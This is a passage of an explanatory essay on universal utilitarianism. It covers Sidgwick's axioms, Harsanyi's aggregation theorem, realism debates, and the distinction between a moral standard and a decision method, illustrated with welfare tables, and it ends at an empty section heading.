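# Universal utilitarianism as a moral standard that no group can fully follow

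## What universal utilitarianism says and why no group can fully follow it

Universal utilitarianism, or the universal standard for short, is a moral theory about which outcomes are better than others and how people ought to act. Under this theory, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, and the best act is whichever available act leads to the best outcome. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The total includes every being whose life can go well or badly and counts them all equally.

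Universal utilitarianism belongs to the utilitarian tradition of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which ran in Britain from the late eighteenth century to the start of the twentieth. Sidgwick (1838–1900) taught moral philosophy at Cambridge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) treats his main book, *Methods of Ethics* (1907), as in many ways the high point of that tradition. In it, he counts conduct as objectively right when, in the circumstances, it will produce the most happiness on the whole, taking into account everyone whose happiness it affects. This standard is very hard to follow literally because nobody can trace all the effects of an act, and hardly anyone gives a stranger's happiness the same weight as their own. Large groups also find it hard to act together even when they agree about the goal.

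### Four parts and a sum

In *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) divide utilitarianism into four parts: consequentialism, welfarism, impartiality and aggregationism. A person can accept some of these and reject others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Consequentialism is the family of theories that judge acts, rules or motives only by the value of their consequences. Consequentialists object to breaking promises because doing so usually causes harm, but they would approve of breaking one if that were the only way to save a life. Deontologists think morality consists in following rules, such as the rule against lying, even when breaking them would have better consequences.

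Welfarism is the claim that only the welfare of individuals affects how good an outcome is. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, even when it benefits some people and harms nobody, rejects welfarism. So does someone who values a forest apart from what it does for the creatures that live in it or enjoy it. Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is. Sidgwick thought it was pleasure minus pain, others think it is the satisfaction of preferences, and still others list several goods, such as knowledge and friendship.

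Impartiality means that a given amount of welfare has the same value no matter whose it is. Sidgwick described this as the point of view of the universe, from which no one person's good matters more than another's. Utilitarians therefore give no basic priority to themselves, their families or their compatriots, though they may have practical reasons for looking after the people nearest to them. Unlike prioritarians, they also give no extra weight to the worst off.

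Aggregationism is the claim that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it. It implies that preventing some very large number of mild headaches would be better than saving one life, which many people resist. Anti-aggregationists deny that any number of headaches could be as bad as a death. MacAskill and colleagues answer that most people already accept such trade-offs, because they oppose very low speed limits that would save a few lives but inconvenience many drivers. This is evidence about what people tolerate, but aggregationism still needs its own arguments.

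Together the four parts give a formula for the value V of an outcome:

V = Σ w(i)

Here w(i) is the welfare of individual i in that outcome, which is negative if the life goes badly on the whole, and Σ means adding up over all individuals. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a theory of this kind additive, because each individual contributes to the value of a world independently of the others. A theory that ranks worlds by average welfare is not additive, since how much one more person changes the average depends on how well everyone else is doing. As *Person-affecting utilitarianism* points out, the formula fixes only the form of the theory, and one still has to specify what kind of value to add up. The universal standard adds up welfare.

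Suppose three people, Ada, Ben and Cora, share a well. They can ration the water equally or let everyone draw freely, in which case Cora, who lives furthest away, will often find the well empty.

| Policy | Ada | Ben | Cora | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ration the water | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Draw freely | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 |

Ada and Ben would each do better by drawing freely, and they would win a vote. But they would gain one unit each while Cora would lose five, so rationing is the better policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* treats the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" as misleading because a policy can benefit most people and still lower the total, if the rest lose more than the majority gains.

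Now suppose Cora has a small spring of her own, so that drawing freely would leave her at 5 instead of 1. The total for drawing freely rises to 19, which makes it the better policy, even though Cora still loses by it and the three are no longer equal. Equality matters in itself only when two totals are the same. Sidgwick thought we should then prefer the equal distribution, because only unequal treatment requires a reason. He also thought such cases would be common in practice. Exact ties must be rare, but estimates of happiness are so rough that people will often see no difference between two totals.

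The figures in the table depend on a large assumption, that one scale can measure both Ada's welfare and Cora's. Sidgwick acknowledged this and wrote that without the assumption, trying to maximize the sum would be a mathematical absurdity. The problem remains if welfare consists of satisfied preferences. Asking Ada to choose between two things shows which one she prefers, but not whether she prefers it more strongly than Cora prefers the other. Philosophers have proposed many solutions but agreed on none.

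### What "universal" means

The word "universal" concerns whose welfare counts, not whether everyone accepts the theory or could accept it. "Universal utilitarianism" has no fixed use in the literature. Sidgwick complained that people applied even the word "utilitarianism" to several distinct theories with no necessary connection between them. He proposed the name "Universalistic Hedonism" and used it, although he found it cumbersome. A summary of his article *Pleasure and desire* shortens the name to "Universal Hedonism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "Universal Consequentialism" for just one of the eleven claims it distinguishes within classic utilitarianism.

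Sidgwick chose "universalistic" to contrast his theory with egoistic hedonism, the view that each person ought to seek their own greatest happiness. He observed that both views have the same end, the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, but differ over whose pleasure it is. The universal standard has the same scope as Sidgwick's theory but does not require that pleasure be the only good.

Sidgwick's utilitarianism includes animals, because he found it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. He granted that comparing a person's pains with an animal's is even harder than comparing two people's, but added that every moralist who is unwilling to ignore animal suffering altogether faces the same difficulty. His utilitarianism also includes people not yet born, because he thought that when someone lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness. In his view, the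 only reason to treat future people differently is that the effects of present acts on them are less certain.

Because present acts also influence how many people there will be, Sidgwick had to decide whether to maximise total or average happiness. He chose the total, and noted that economists who wrote about population had often assumed the average. On his view, a population of 14 million with an average welfare of 5 (a total of 70 million) is better than one of 10 million with an average of 6 (a total of 60 million). The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart also leaned towards the total in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). He preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of one million equally happy beings, but admitted he did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise.

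Sidgwick saw that a precise formula for the ideal population would seem faintly ridiculous to most readers, because people can measure so little. He replied that people make better rough calculations when they keep in mind the exact calculation they would make if they had all the facts. This is an early defence of a standard that nobody can apply in full. But imprecise measurement is only one of the ways practice falls short of that standard.

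### Three ways in which practice falls short

The most obvious problem is foresight. To find the best act, a person would have to compare all the consequences of every available act, including effects on people not yet born. Smart first answered that remote effects usually fade away, like the furthest ripples after a stone drops into a pond. But he also gave the counterexample of Adam and Eve deciding whether to have a child. The effects of their decision do not fade, because every later human life depends on it. He thought ordinary parents' decisions were different, since if they have no descendants, other people will probably have more. Still, people usually do not know whether an act's remote effects will be good or bad, so they can apply the theory only if they may ignore those effects. Smart found it plausible that they may, but did not know how to prove it. He added that the same problem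 affects any moral system that includes a duty to do good to others.

Small acts can also have large effects close at hand. Smart borrowed an example from the philosopher A. N. Prior, the nursery rhyme in which a missing horseshoe nail leads to the loss of a shoe, a horse, a rider, a battle and finally a kingdom. The blacksmith had no reason to expect any of this. Smart accepted that the blacksmith's carelessness was very wrong because of its consequences, but held that the blacksmith deserved hardly any blame.

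People also fail to keep to the standard when they know what it requires. Sidgwick thought it much easier to move "in a sort of diagonal" between egoism and universal benevolence than to follow either one consistently. He remarked that few people are so selfish that they never help anyone out of sympathy, and that probably fewer still are so unselfish that they never mistake their own good for everybody's. The failure is partly one of will and partly one of judgement. In an example of Smart's, a man has informally promised to take one job and then receives a better-paid offer. When he weighs the two, he may well underrate the harm of breaking his word and overrate the good he could do with the higher salary. Mill had noticed that some critics called utilitarianism base because they confused it with egoism, while others complained that it expected too much of human nature. Sidgwick considered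 the second complaint more plausible.

Groups face difficulties that an individual acting alone does not. Smart discussed a case from the American philosopher R. B. Brandt. In wartime, the British government asks people to heat their homes to no more than 50°F (10°C) to save gas and electricity. A Frenchman living in England, a strict utilitarian, reasons that nearly everyone else will comply, that one warm house will do no damage, and that his own comfort is a gain. So he heats his rooms to 70°F. Smart conceded that a utilitarian has to agree with the Frenchman if he can keep it secret. The argument works only because very few of his neighbours reason the same way.

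If everyone in England reasoned like the Frenchman, his argument would no longer settle what any of them should do. Each person would have to know what the others were going to do before deciding. If they all turned up the heating, the fuel would run short. If none of them did, they would miss out on a little harmless comfort, which a strict utilitarian must also regret. Even if they were all benevolent and knew everything about the fuel supply, they could not work out what to do from that alone. Partial compliance, in which only some members of a group do what a principle requires of all, is more common in real life. Those who comply then have to ask whether their share of the work still does any good, and whether they should do more to make up for the rest.

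These failures are distinct. A group could be selfish without misjudging the consequences of its acts, or the reverse. Even a group with perfect knowledge and good will would still need a way to decide which of the Frenchman's neighbours may have a warm house. Any real group has all these problems at once, since its members have limited foresight, favour themselves to some degree and depend on one another's choices.

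Whether this counts against the universal standard depends in part on the word "objective", which philosophers use in two ways. A moral claim is objective in the mind-independent sense if it is true whatever anyone believes or feels about it, as Sidgwick supposed when he wrote that what is really right cannot "without error, be disapproved by any other mind". The rightness of an act is objective in the outcome-dependent sense if it depends on what actually happens, whatever the person who acted had reason to expect. A philosopher can accept one kind of objectivity without the other. Smart, for example, reserved the word "right" for the act that actually produces the best results, but he took ultimate moral principles to express attitudes and feelings.

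People use a moral standard to explain what makes an act right, to decide what to do, to judge whether a change has been an improvement, and to settle whom to praise or blame. Which of these uses still work when foresight is limited, which when individuals are inconsistent, and which when groups coordinate badly or comply only in part?

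## Whether the standard could be objective, and why it counts everyone equally

People who judge conduct by the universal standard usually take it to be more than a personal preference. Sidgwick thought that moral judgements do more than report feelings, because the person making one also seems to know something. If he was right, the standard could be true in the mind-independent sense. But no experiment could show that everyone's welfare counts equally, so its defenders need other support. Sidgwick appealed to principles he found self-evident. The economist John Harsanyi later started from rules for consistent choice under risk.

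### Sidgwick's axioms

Sidgwick looked for moral principles as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals. Ordinary moral rules failed this test because even a rule such as "I ought to keep my promises", however true, seemed to him to need a justification. He found three more abstract principles that seemed to need none.

Under the axiom of justice, if it would be wrong for Ben to treat Ada in a certain way, it cannot be right for Ada to treat Ben that way merely because they are two different people. Some difference in their natures or circumstances must make the difference in treatment reasonable. Since the axiom leaves open which differences are reasonable, its main effect is to put the burden of proof on people who treat others in ways they would complain about if they were treated that way themselves.

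The axiom of prudence is that people ought to care equally about every part of their own lives. A pleasure ten years from now may deserve less weight than one today because it is less certain, but not merely because it is later.

Sidgwick derived the axiom of benevolence from the claims that the point of view of the universe is impartial and that rational beings ought to aim at good generally, so far as their efforts can attain it, and not just at some part of it. It follows that people ought to care about anyone else's good as much as their own, unless the other person's good is smaller, or harder to know or to bring about.

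Mill argued that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick objected that if Ada desires her own happiness and Ben desires his, it doesn't follow that anyone desires the happiness of both. He thought benevolence filled this gap by giving each of them a reason to care about the other's happiness.

The axioms refer to "good" without settling what is good. Sidgwick argued that it is happiness, partly because people seem to value knowledge, beauty and freedom roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. He admitted that this could not be conclusive, since some thoughtful people value knowledge for its own sake. He also could not construct a common scale for comparing truth, beauty and happiness, and he challenged his opponents to find one. Anthony Skelton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia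 of Philosophy, calls Sidgwick's argument for hedonism "a mess". The universal standard doesn't need that argument, because it leaves open what welfare is. But anyone who thinks welfare consists of several goods still has to meet Sidgwick's challenge, since they need rates of exchange between those goods before they can add them up.

### The egoist's reply

Sidgwick did not think his case could convince everyone. Egoists can hold that they ought to seek their own happiness without claiming that it is part of a universal good. The argument for benevolence depends on that second claim, so it does not work against them. Ada will feel her own toothache but never Ben's, and Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", so he did not see how to prove egoists wrong.

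Sidgwick was also drawn to egoism. Skelton, in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, describes the resulting "dualism of practical reason" as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality. Suppose Ada can spare Ben a year of pain by enduring a month of it, and nobody will ever repay her. Benevolence requires her to do it, but rational egoism forbids it. If two conflicting principles can both seem self-evident, then seeming self-evident does not guarantee truth, which weakens the support that Sidgwick's method gives to benevolence.

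The conflict would disappear if doing one's duty always served one's own interest in the end, for instance because God rewarded it. Sidgwick wished this were so but found he had no intuition that it was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he and his wife Eleanor hoped psychical research would produce evidence of survival after death, which they considered a vital support for morality, but the results were less conclusive than they had wished. Without such a guarantee, he thought, people would still have reason to do their duty in the ordinary cases where it agrees with self-interest. Where the two conflicted, reason could not settle what to do, and people would act on whichever non-rational impulses were stronger.

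John Skorupski denied that there is a dualism of practical reason. According to O'Neill's *Sidgwick on Practical Reason*, Skorupski argued that practical reason contains many principles if understood broadly and only one if understood narrowly. The broad reading does not help utilitarians much, since egoism could be one of the many principles. The narrow reading helps them only if the single principle is benevolence.

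### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Impartiality also does not require adding up everyone's welfare. One can treat individuals equally and still rank outcomes by average welfare, or give extra weight to whoever is worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill and Sidgwick took it for granted that one should add. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave an argument for adding.

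His theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that give each possible outcome some probability. It has three assumptions:

1. For each individual, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that individual obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the Pareto condition.)

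Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under risk. If a ranking obeys its axioms, one can assign a number, called a utility, to every outcome so that the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. To find the expected utility of a lottery, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Harsanyi proved that, under the three assumptions, the overall value W of an outcome is a weighted sum:

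W = Σ a(i)u(i)

Here u(i) is the utility of the outcome for individual i, and a(i) is a weight for that individual.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each of them and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, so that it has utility 0.6 for her. Suppose, likewise, that a strawberry has utility 0.8 for Bob. On the overall scale, a banana for each of them is worth 1 and a coconut for each is worth 0. Suppose also that a banana for one and a coconut for the other is worth 0.5, whoever gets the banana.

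How good is it to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry? Consider two ways of using a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Opposite luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Whether Ann and Bob have the same luck or opposite luck, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By the Pareto condition, the two lotteries are therefore equally good overall. Since two coconuts are worth nothing, an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob must together be worth the sum of the two outcomes in which only one of them gets a coconut. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is as good as a 60% chance of the outcome worth 0.5, so it is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.8 × 0.5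 = 0.4. The apple and strawberry together are therefore worth 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

I chose equal weights for Ann and Bob in this example, but the theorem does not require them.

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up people's welfare, but as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, Harsanyi did not identify the weights. Showing that the weights are equal requires the impartiality principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Sidgwick's claim about the point of view of the universe plays the same role.

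All three assumptions are open to dispute. An egalitarian may reject the Pareto condition and prefer shared luck, because Ann and Bob then fare similarly whichever way the coin falls, while opposite luck always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other without. Others doubt that the overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to receive a single indivisible prize, the theory makes tossing a coin for it no better than handing it to Ann, though the toss seems fairer. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the overall ranking still comes close to a weighted sum when departures from the Pareto condition are small, but the egalitarian's departure need not be small.

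The theorem also assumes a fixed population, so it does not determine whether to maximise total or average welfare. In a companion argument, Harsanyi imagined a rational observer with an equal chance of being anyone. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* reports that this observer ranks outcomes by average utility, which gives the same ranking as total utility when the number of people is fixed.

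### What the utilities measure

The best-known objection is that the theorem is correct but its conclusion is not utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities represent how lotteries rank for a person, whereas utilitarians want to add up welfare. The economist Amartya Sen complained that the theorem contains no independent concept of individual welfare to add up. John Weymark's *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) traces the objection to the claim that expected utility theory is ordinal, meaning that its numbers represent only the order of a ranking, while Harsanyi's conclusion needs numbers that also measure the size of differences.

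Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of their welfare. If Ann and Bob each have 5 units of welfare, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If Ann has 10 and Bob has 0, they add up to about 3.2. The total welfare is 10 in both cases, but the equal outcome has the higher sum of utilities. The theorem then supports prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem ties the right attitude to risk within a life to the right attitude to inequality between lives. If someone's utility is the square root of their welfare, 5 units for certain is better for them than an even chance of 10 or 0. People who think instead that the gamble is as good for a person as the certain 5 cannot, given the assumptions, prefer two lives at 5 to one at 10 and one at 0. Getting from the theorem to utilitarianism requires showing that the gamble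 and the certain 5 are equally good for the person, which is implausible at first sight.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that Sen and Weymark assume too much about welfare. In her view, nobody before the 1940s had a precise enough concept of welfare to settle whether one gain was twice as large as another, just as calling one box "twice the size" of another could refer to its sides or its volume. Choices between lotteries are one way to make the concept precise, and if utilitarians define welfare that way, Harsanyi's sum is a sum of welfare. If Greaves is right, a utilitarian and a prioritarian who rank all outcomes and lotteries alike may disagree only about how to assign numbers to welfare.

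Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen differently. They start with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that anyone else who meets the conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers. This connects the theorem to classical utilitarianism, but it does not make the weights equal. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they aim to answer Sen, not to justify utilitarianism itself.

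### Whether the standard only expresses desires

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require a mind-independent morality. Greaves notes that Harsanyi and most of his commentators treat the rankings as preferences, so someone could accept all three assumptions as a description of what they want.

In *Whose Utilitarianism?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) came to think that his utilitarianism was of this kind. He imagined waking in a distant future where people spend all their time stimulating their brains' pleasure centres and have engineered away every other desire. A scientist could either build them a better pleasure machine or restore their capacity to enjoy art, science and love. Alexander thought utilitarianism clearly favoured the machine, but his intuitions clearly favoured restoring that capacity. He concluded that he had accepted utilitarianism only where it matched his intuitions, and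 that his real maxim was "Maximize the world's resemblance to W", where W is the world he most desires.

On this view, Alexander could still argue about morality, because he could be mistaken about what he would want on reflection. But an outside observer could not rank his maxim above a tyrant's without relying on her own desires, and Alexander considered this a serious loss.

The example counts less against the universal standard than against some accounts of welfare. If knowledge and love are part of welfare, restoring them might raise the total. The deeper disagreement is about what a clash between a theory and an intuition shows. Alexander did not think his intuitions were about anything, so he saw such a clash as one between the theory and his desires. A realist, who believes in mind-independent moral truths, sees it as evidence that the theory is false.

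Realists defend this use of intuitions by noting that other subjects depend on them too. For example, people believe that a statement and its denial cannot both be true because it seems so on reflection, and they have no more basic support for it. Disagreement about morality does not show that there are no moral facts, since people also disagree about physics.

Anti-realists often reply that evolution explains moral intuitions without any moral facts. Natural selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. Sidgwick dismissed an early version of this argument because nobody had shown that the causes of his axioms tended to make them false. The modern version needs only the weaker claim that those causes had nothing to do with truth. It seems to threaten egoism more than benevolence, because concern for oneself has obvious reproductive advantages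 and equal concern for strangers does not. Some utilitarians use this difference to break Sidgwick's tie between the two. They must assume that reasoning can reach moral truths that evolution gave us no particular tendency to believe, and anti-realists deny that it can.

A third possibility is that moral judgements are attempts to state facts that always fail. *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* develops this idea from Sidgwick's fear that the conflict between egoism and utilitarianism would bring down his whole system. It replaces that conflict with a proof by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that several plausible claims about populations cannot all be true. If all of them are true by definition of "good", then the concept of goodness is contradictory, and nothing is good, just as nothing is a round square.

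Universal utilitarians can escape the argument by rejecting one of its claims, which is roughly that adding some number of superb lives is at least as good as adding any number of lives barely worth living, together with some bad ones. On the universal standard, enough lives barely worth living always produce a larger total. Many people find this repugnant, but it is consistent. The argument also depends on its claims being true by definition, which *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* defends as plausible but not certain.

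Even if anti-realists are right, some questions about the standard have factual answers. For example, whether a vaccination programme raises total welfare does not depend on what anyone thinks of utilitarianism. But anti-realists hold that no fact can settle whether to care about the total.

### Whether a standard that nobody can follow could be true

Truth is the standard for beliefs, and nobody fully meets that standard either. Everyone has some false beliefs, and no method of inquiry removes them all. For example, nobody will ever know exactly how many people were alive when Julius Caesar died, but there is a correct answer, and a guess of 200 million is much better than a guess of 2 million. So a standard can be correct, and can distinguish better attempts from worse ones, even if nobody can fully meet it.

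The comparison with truth fits the part of universal utilitarianism that ranks outcomes. A world without malaria would be better than this one even if nobody knew how to bring it about. The comparison fits less well with the claim that each person ought to produce the best outcome, because people are not obliged to believe every truth. If people ought to do only what they can do, their limits may affect what is right without affecting which outcome is best. The comparison also doesn't favor the universal standard over its rivals, since their defenders could use it equally well.

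Some philosophers think that morality is unlike truth because people have to live by it together. Bernard Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, objected that Sidgwick's standpoint separates the theory that justifies people's conduct from the dispositions that make them who they are. A father who looks after his daughter because he loves her does not think of her as one being among billions, and he might be a worse father if he did. Williams thought this gap led to a morality that only some people could know about.

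Alexander proposed another way to build sharing into morality. Suppose half of a population wants to burn down churches and the other half wants to burn down abortion clinics. Both halves would gain from a treaty protecting both kinds of building, and Alexander suggested that people could act on the treaty they would have signed after perfect negotiation. A rule that nobody could keep would be a poor term in such a treaty. If morality consists of terms like these, it does count against a moral rule that nobody can follow it.

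The dispute therefore depends on what a moral theory is for. Sidgwick wrote the *Methods* out of the disinterested curiosity that he credited with the great discoveries of physics, and a standard sought for that reason does not have to be one people can live by. Someone who wants a code for a community has good reason to reject the universal standard as that code, but can still use it to compare codes.

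### Rival accounts of the good

If being hard to follow does not refute a standard, then being easy to follow does not support it either. But anyone who counts difficulty against the universal standard should check whether the alternatives are easier to follow. Suppose Ann and Bob can share what they have equally, let Ann take nearly everything, or share equally and have a child whose life will be modestly good.

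| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Child | Total | Average | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share equally | 5 | 5 | none | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Ann takes nearly everything | 11 | 0 | none | 11 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Share equally and have a child | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 5.9 |

The total ranks the child first and equal sharing last. The average ranks Ann taking nearly everything first and the child last. The sum of square roots, a simple prioritarian measure, ranks the child first and Ann taking nearly everything last.

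Average welfare is harder to apply than total welfare. If the average covers all times, Ann and Bob would need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt to tell whether having the child would make the world better. The average view is no easier to live by, because it too gives strangers as much weight as oneself.

Giving extra weight to the worse off requires more information than maximizing the total, because one has to know how well off people already are as well as how much they stand to gain. One also has to decide how much extra weight to give. Well-off people would have to sacrifice more, since they should sometimes give up a larger benefit so that a poorer person can have a smaller one.

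Some philosophers hold that only the reduction of suffering matters, which makes a few questions easier. In Smart's example, Adam and Eve could not tell whether the distant effects of having a child would be good or bad. If only suffering counts, they should have no children, because every later life would contain some suffering and nobody else exists whose suffering their descendants could relieve. Few people would accept that answer. Where many people already exist, an act's long-run effects on suffering are as hard to foresee as its effects on happiness, and a stranger's pain still counts as much as one's own.

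Anti-aggregationists compare individuals' losses one at a time, so they can ignore headaches, however many there are, and have fewer effects to foresee. But remote effects include deaths too. Anti-aggregationists also have to decide how to treat risk. A higher speed limit gives each person a tiny extra chance of dying, and in a large country it will almost certainly kill someone. The convenience of faster travel could be weighed against the tiny risk to each person or against the death of whoever is killed.

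Egoism is the only one of these rivals whose relevant effects are clearly easier to foresee. Egoists have to consider only their own lives, which will last some decades, and they already care about themselves. Even so, people put off going to the dentist and regret it. Sidgwick thought that people who attend only to their own happiness tend to be less happy, partly because they miss the pleasures of caring about others for their own sake. And in some situations, everyone in a group of consistent egoists ends up worse off, by their own standard, than if none of them had been egoists.

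## The difference between a standard and a way of deciding

Egoists who aim only at their own happiness tend to be less happy, and people who aim directly at everyone's welfare may likewise produce less welfare. Most defenders of universal utilitarianism accept this, but reply that the fault is in a way of deciding, not in the standard. A standard, or criterion of rightness, is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can apply it. A decision method is the set of rules, habits or calculations people actually use to choose. In chess, checkmate settles who wins, but a beginner who looks for a checkmate on every move will usually lose to one who follows simple rules about guarding the king and bringing out the pieces. The rules are good because they lead to more checkmates, even if the player following them rarely thinks about checkmate.

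### Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick on applying the principle

The distinction between a standard and a way of deciding is older than its name. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham gave unusually detailed instructions for judging acts by calculation. The value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, one must also consider how likely its pleasures are to lead to further pleasures or to pains, and how many people it affects. One subtracts the pains from the pleasures for each person and then adds up the balances.

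Right after giving these instructions, Bentham wrote that people should not be expected to follow them before every moral judgment or act of legislation. But he thought people could keep the full process in view, and that the closer they came to it, the more exact their judgments would be. He thought buyers of land already did something similar. They pay more for an estate if they will hold it longer, get it sooner or be surer of getting it. They leave out the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it.

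In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill answered critics who complained that nobody has time to work out the effects of an act before doing it. He compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanack, a book of tables that sailors used to find their longitude. Astronomers had done the hardest calculations in advance, so sailors did not have to. Mill thought that people had likewise learned from experience how to answer common moral questions, and did not have to work out afresh whether murder and theft are harmful. He called such rules secondary principles. In his view, they rest on the principle of utility and can be improved, and when two of them conflict, people have to go back to the principle itself.

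The comparison with an almanac is imperfect. Eggleston (2014) notes in *Act utilitarianism* that experience teaches only the tendencies of actions, whereas on the utilitarian view the rightness of an act depends on all its effects, however delayed or unusual. Astronomers can also check their tables against the sky, but nobody can observe an act's total effect on welfare. Secondary principles are therefore practical but incomplete knowledge, and less exact than an almanac.

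Sidgwick wrote that the end that determines whether an act is right need not always be the end people consciously aim at. He added that if experience shows people produce more happiness when they often act from affection or ambition than when they always act from universal benevolence, utilitarians should prefer those motives.

Sidgwick trusted existing moral rules less than Mill did. He warned against the temptation to treat common-sense morality as a ready-made set of "middle axioms" and consult the utilitarian principle only where common sense was unclear. The people who formed those rules sympathized with far fewer people than their actions affected, often traced harms to the wrong causes, and wanted to please the powerful. Even a good rule can become harmful when circumstances change quickly. He concluded that utilitarians have a duty to revise the rules thoroughly, and for that they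 need a standard other than the rules themselves.

### Bales's argument

Bales (1971) gave the distinction its modern form in *Act-utilitarianism*. Act utilitarianism is the universal standard applied to single acts. In an article whose Polish version is *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), Bales set out the objections he wanted to answer.

Some critics argued that utilitarianism defeats itself in practice. Someone who stops to weigh the merits of saving a drowning man has in effect chosen to let him drown. Others argued that it leads to an infinite regress. If a person has to choose between A and B, calculating which is better is itself an act, C, so a consistent act utilitarian must first ask whether to do A, B or C. Working that out is a further act, D, and so on. Utilitarians had usually answered that people can follow rules of thumb, such as "keep your promises",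 to avoid calculating. The critics replied that the utilitarian still has to decide each time whether to follow the rule or consider the case on its merits, so the regress returns.

Bales's reply comes down to a short argument:

1. Act utilitarianism states what makes an act right, namely that no alternative would produce more welfare.
2. A statement of what makes acts right does not settle how people should try to find the right ones.
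3. The critics' objections show at most that estimating and comparing consequences before every act is a bad way of finding them.
4. So the objections do not show that act utilitarianism is false.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which also holds in other subjects. A metal is gold because of the number of protons in its atoms, but a jeweller tests it with acid. If calculating is only one possible method of deciding, an act utilitarian has no general duty to calculate, so the regress never starts.

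According to Cekić (2018), in *Utilitarizam*, Bales mentioned throwing dice, drawing cards and strictly following rules as methods of deciding that act utilitarianism does not rule out in advance. He did not think all methods were equally good. An act utilitarian should favour whichever most reliably picks out the acts that maximise welfare, and whether calculating case by case is the most reliable method is a question of fact. Bales did not claim to have shown that act utilitarianism is true.

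### A rule that beats calculation

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, lists what people would have to know to calculate properly: all the acts open to them, all the possible consequences of each, and how good or bad and how probable those consequences would be. Finding this out can take more time than it is worth. In his example, someone who walks to work is choosing between two cheap bicycles, and loses 45 minutes every working day until he buys one. After sixty working days of research he has lost 45 hours, probably more than the difference between the bicycles could ever make up for. People also make mistakes when they hurry, and they judge in their own favour.

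Suppose Ada makes a hundred promises in a year. Each promise she keeps gives the person she made it to 10 units of welfare. Keeping it reduces her own welfare by 2 units in sixty cases, 6 in thirty and 14 in the remaining ten. With perfect and instant judgement, she would break only the last ten, and the total gain would be 60 × (10 − 2) + 30 × (10 − 6) = 600 units.

If Ada keeps every promise, she loses 4 units on each of those ten, and the total is 560. Suppose she calculates, and each calculation uses up 1 unit in time and worry. Even if she always gets the answer right, the total falls to 500. Suppose instead that calculating takes no time or worry, but Ada counts her own burdens double. A burden of 6 then looks to her like 12, and she breaks thirty promises she should have kept.

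| How Ada decides | Promises kept | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, instant judgement | 90 | 600 |
| Keeps every promise | 100 | 560 |
| Calculates accurately but slowly | 90 | 500 |
| Calculates instantly but with bias | 60 | 480 |
| Calculates slowly and with bias | 60 | 380 |

Either fault alone makes calculating worse than following the rule. If Ada calculates slowly but accurately, she makes the right choice about every promise and still does worse than if she follows the rule and makes ten wrong choices.

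The result depends on the figures, since calculating would beat the rule if each accurate calculation used up less than 0.4 units. A rule without exceptions can also be disastrous. Suppose Ada makes one more promise, to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way she could save a stranger whose death would be a loss of 500 units. If she followed the strict rule, she would walk past him to keep the promise, and the rule's total would fall to 70. The slow and biased calculator would stop to help and end with 379. Hooker therefore adds an overriding rule to prevent disasters, which a person can usually apply without calculating.

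### What other people make of it

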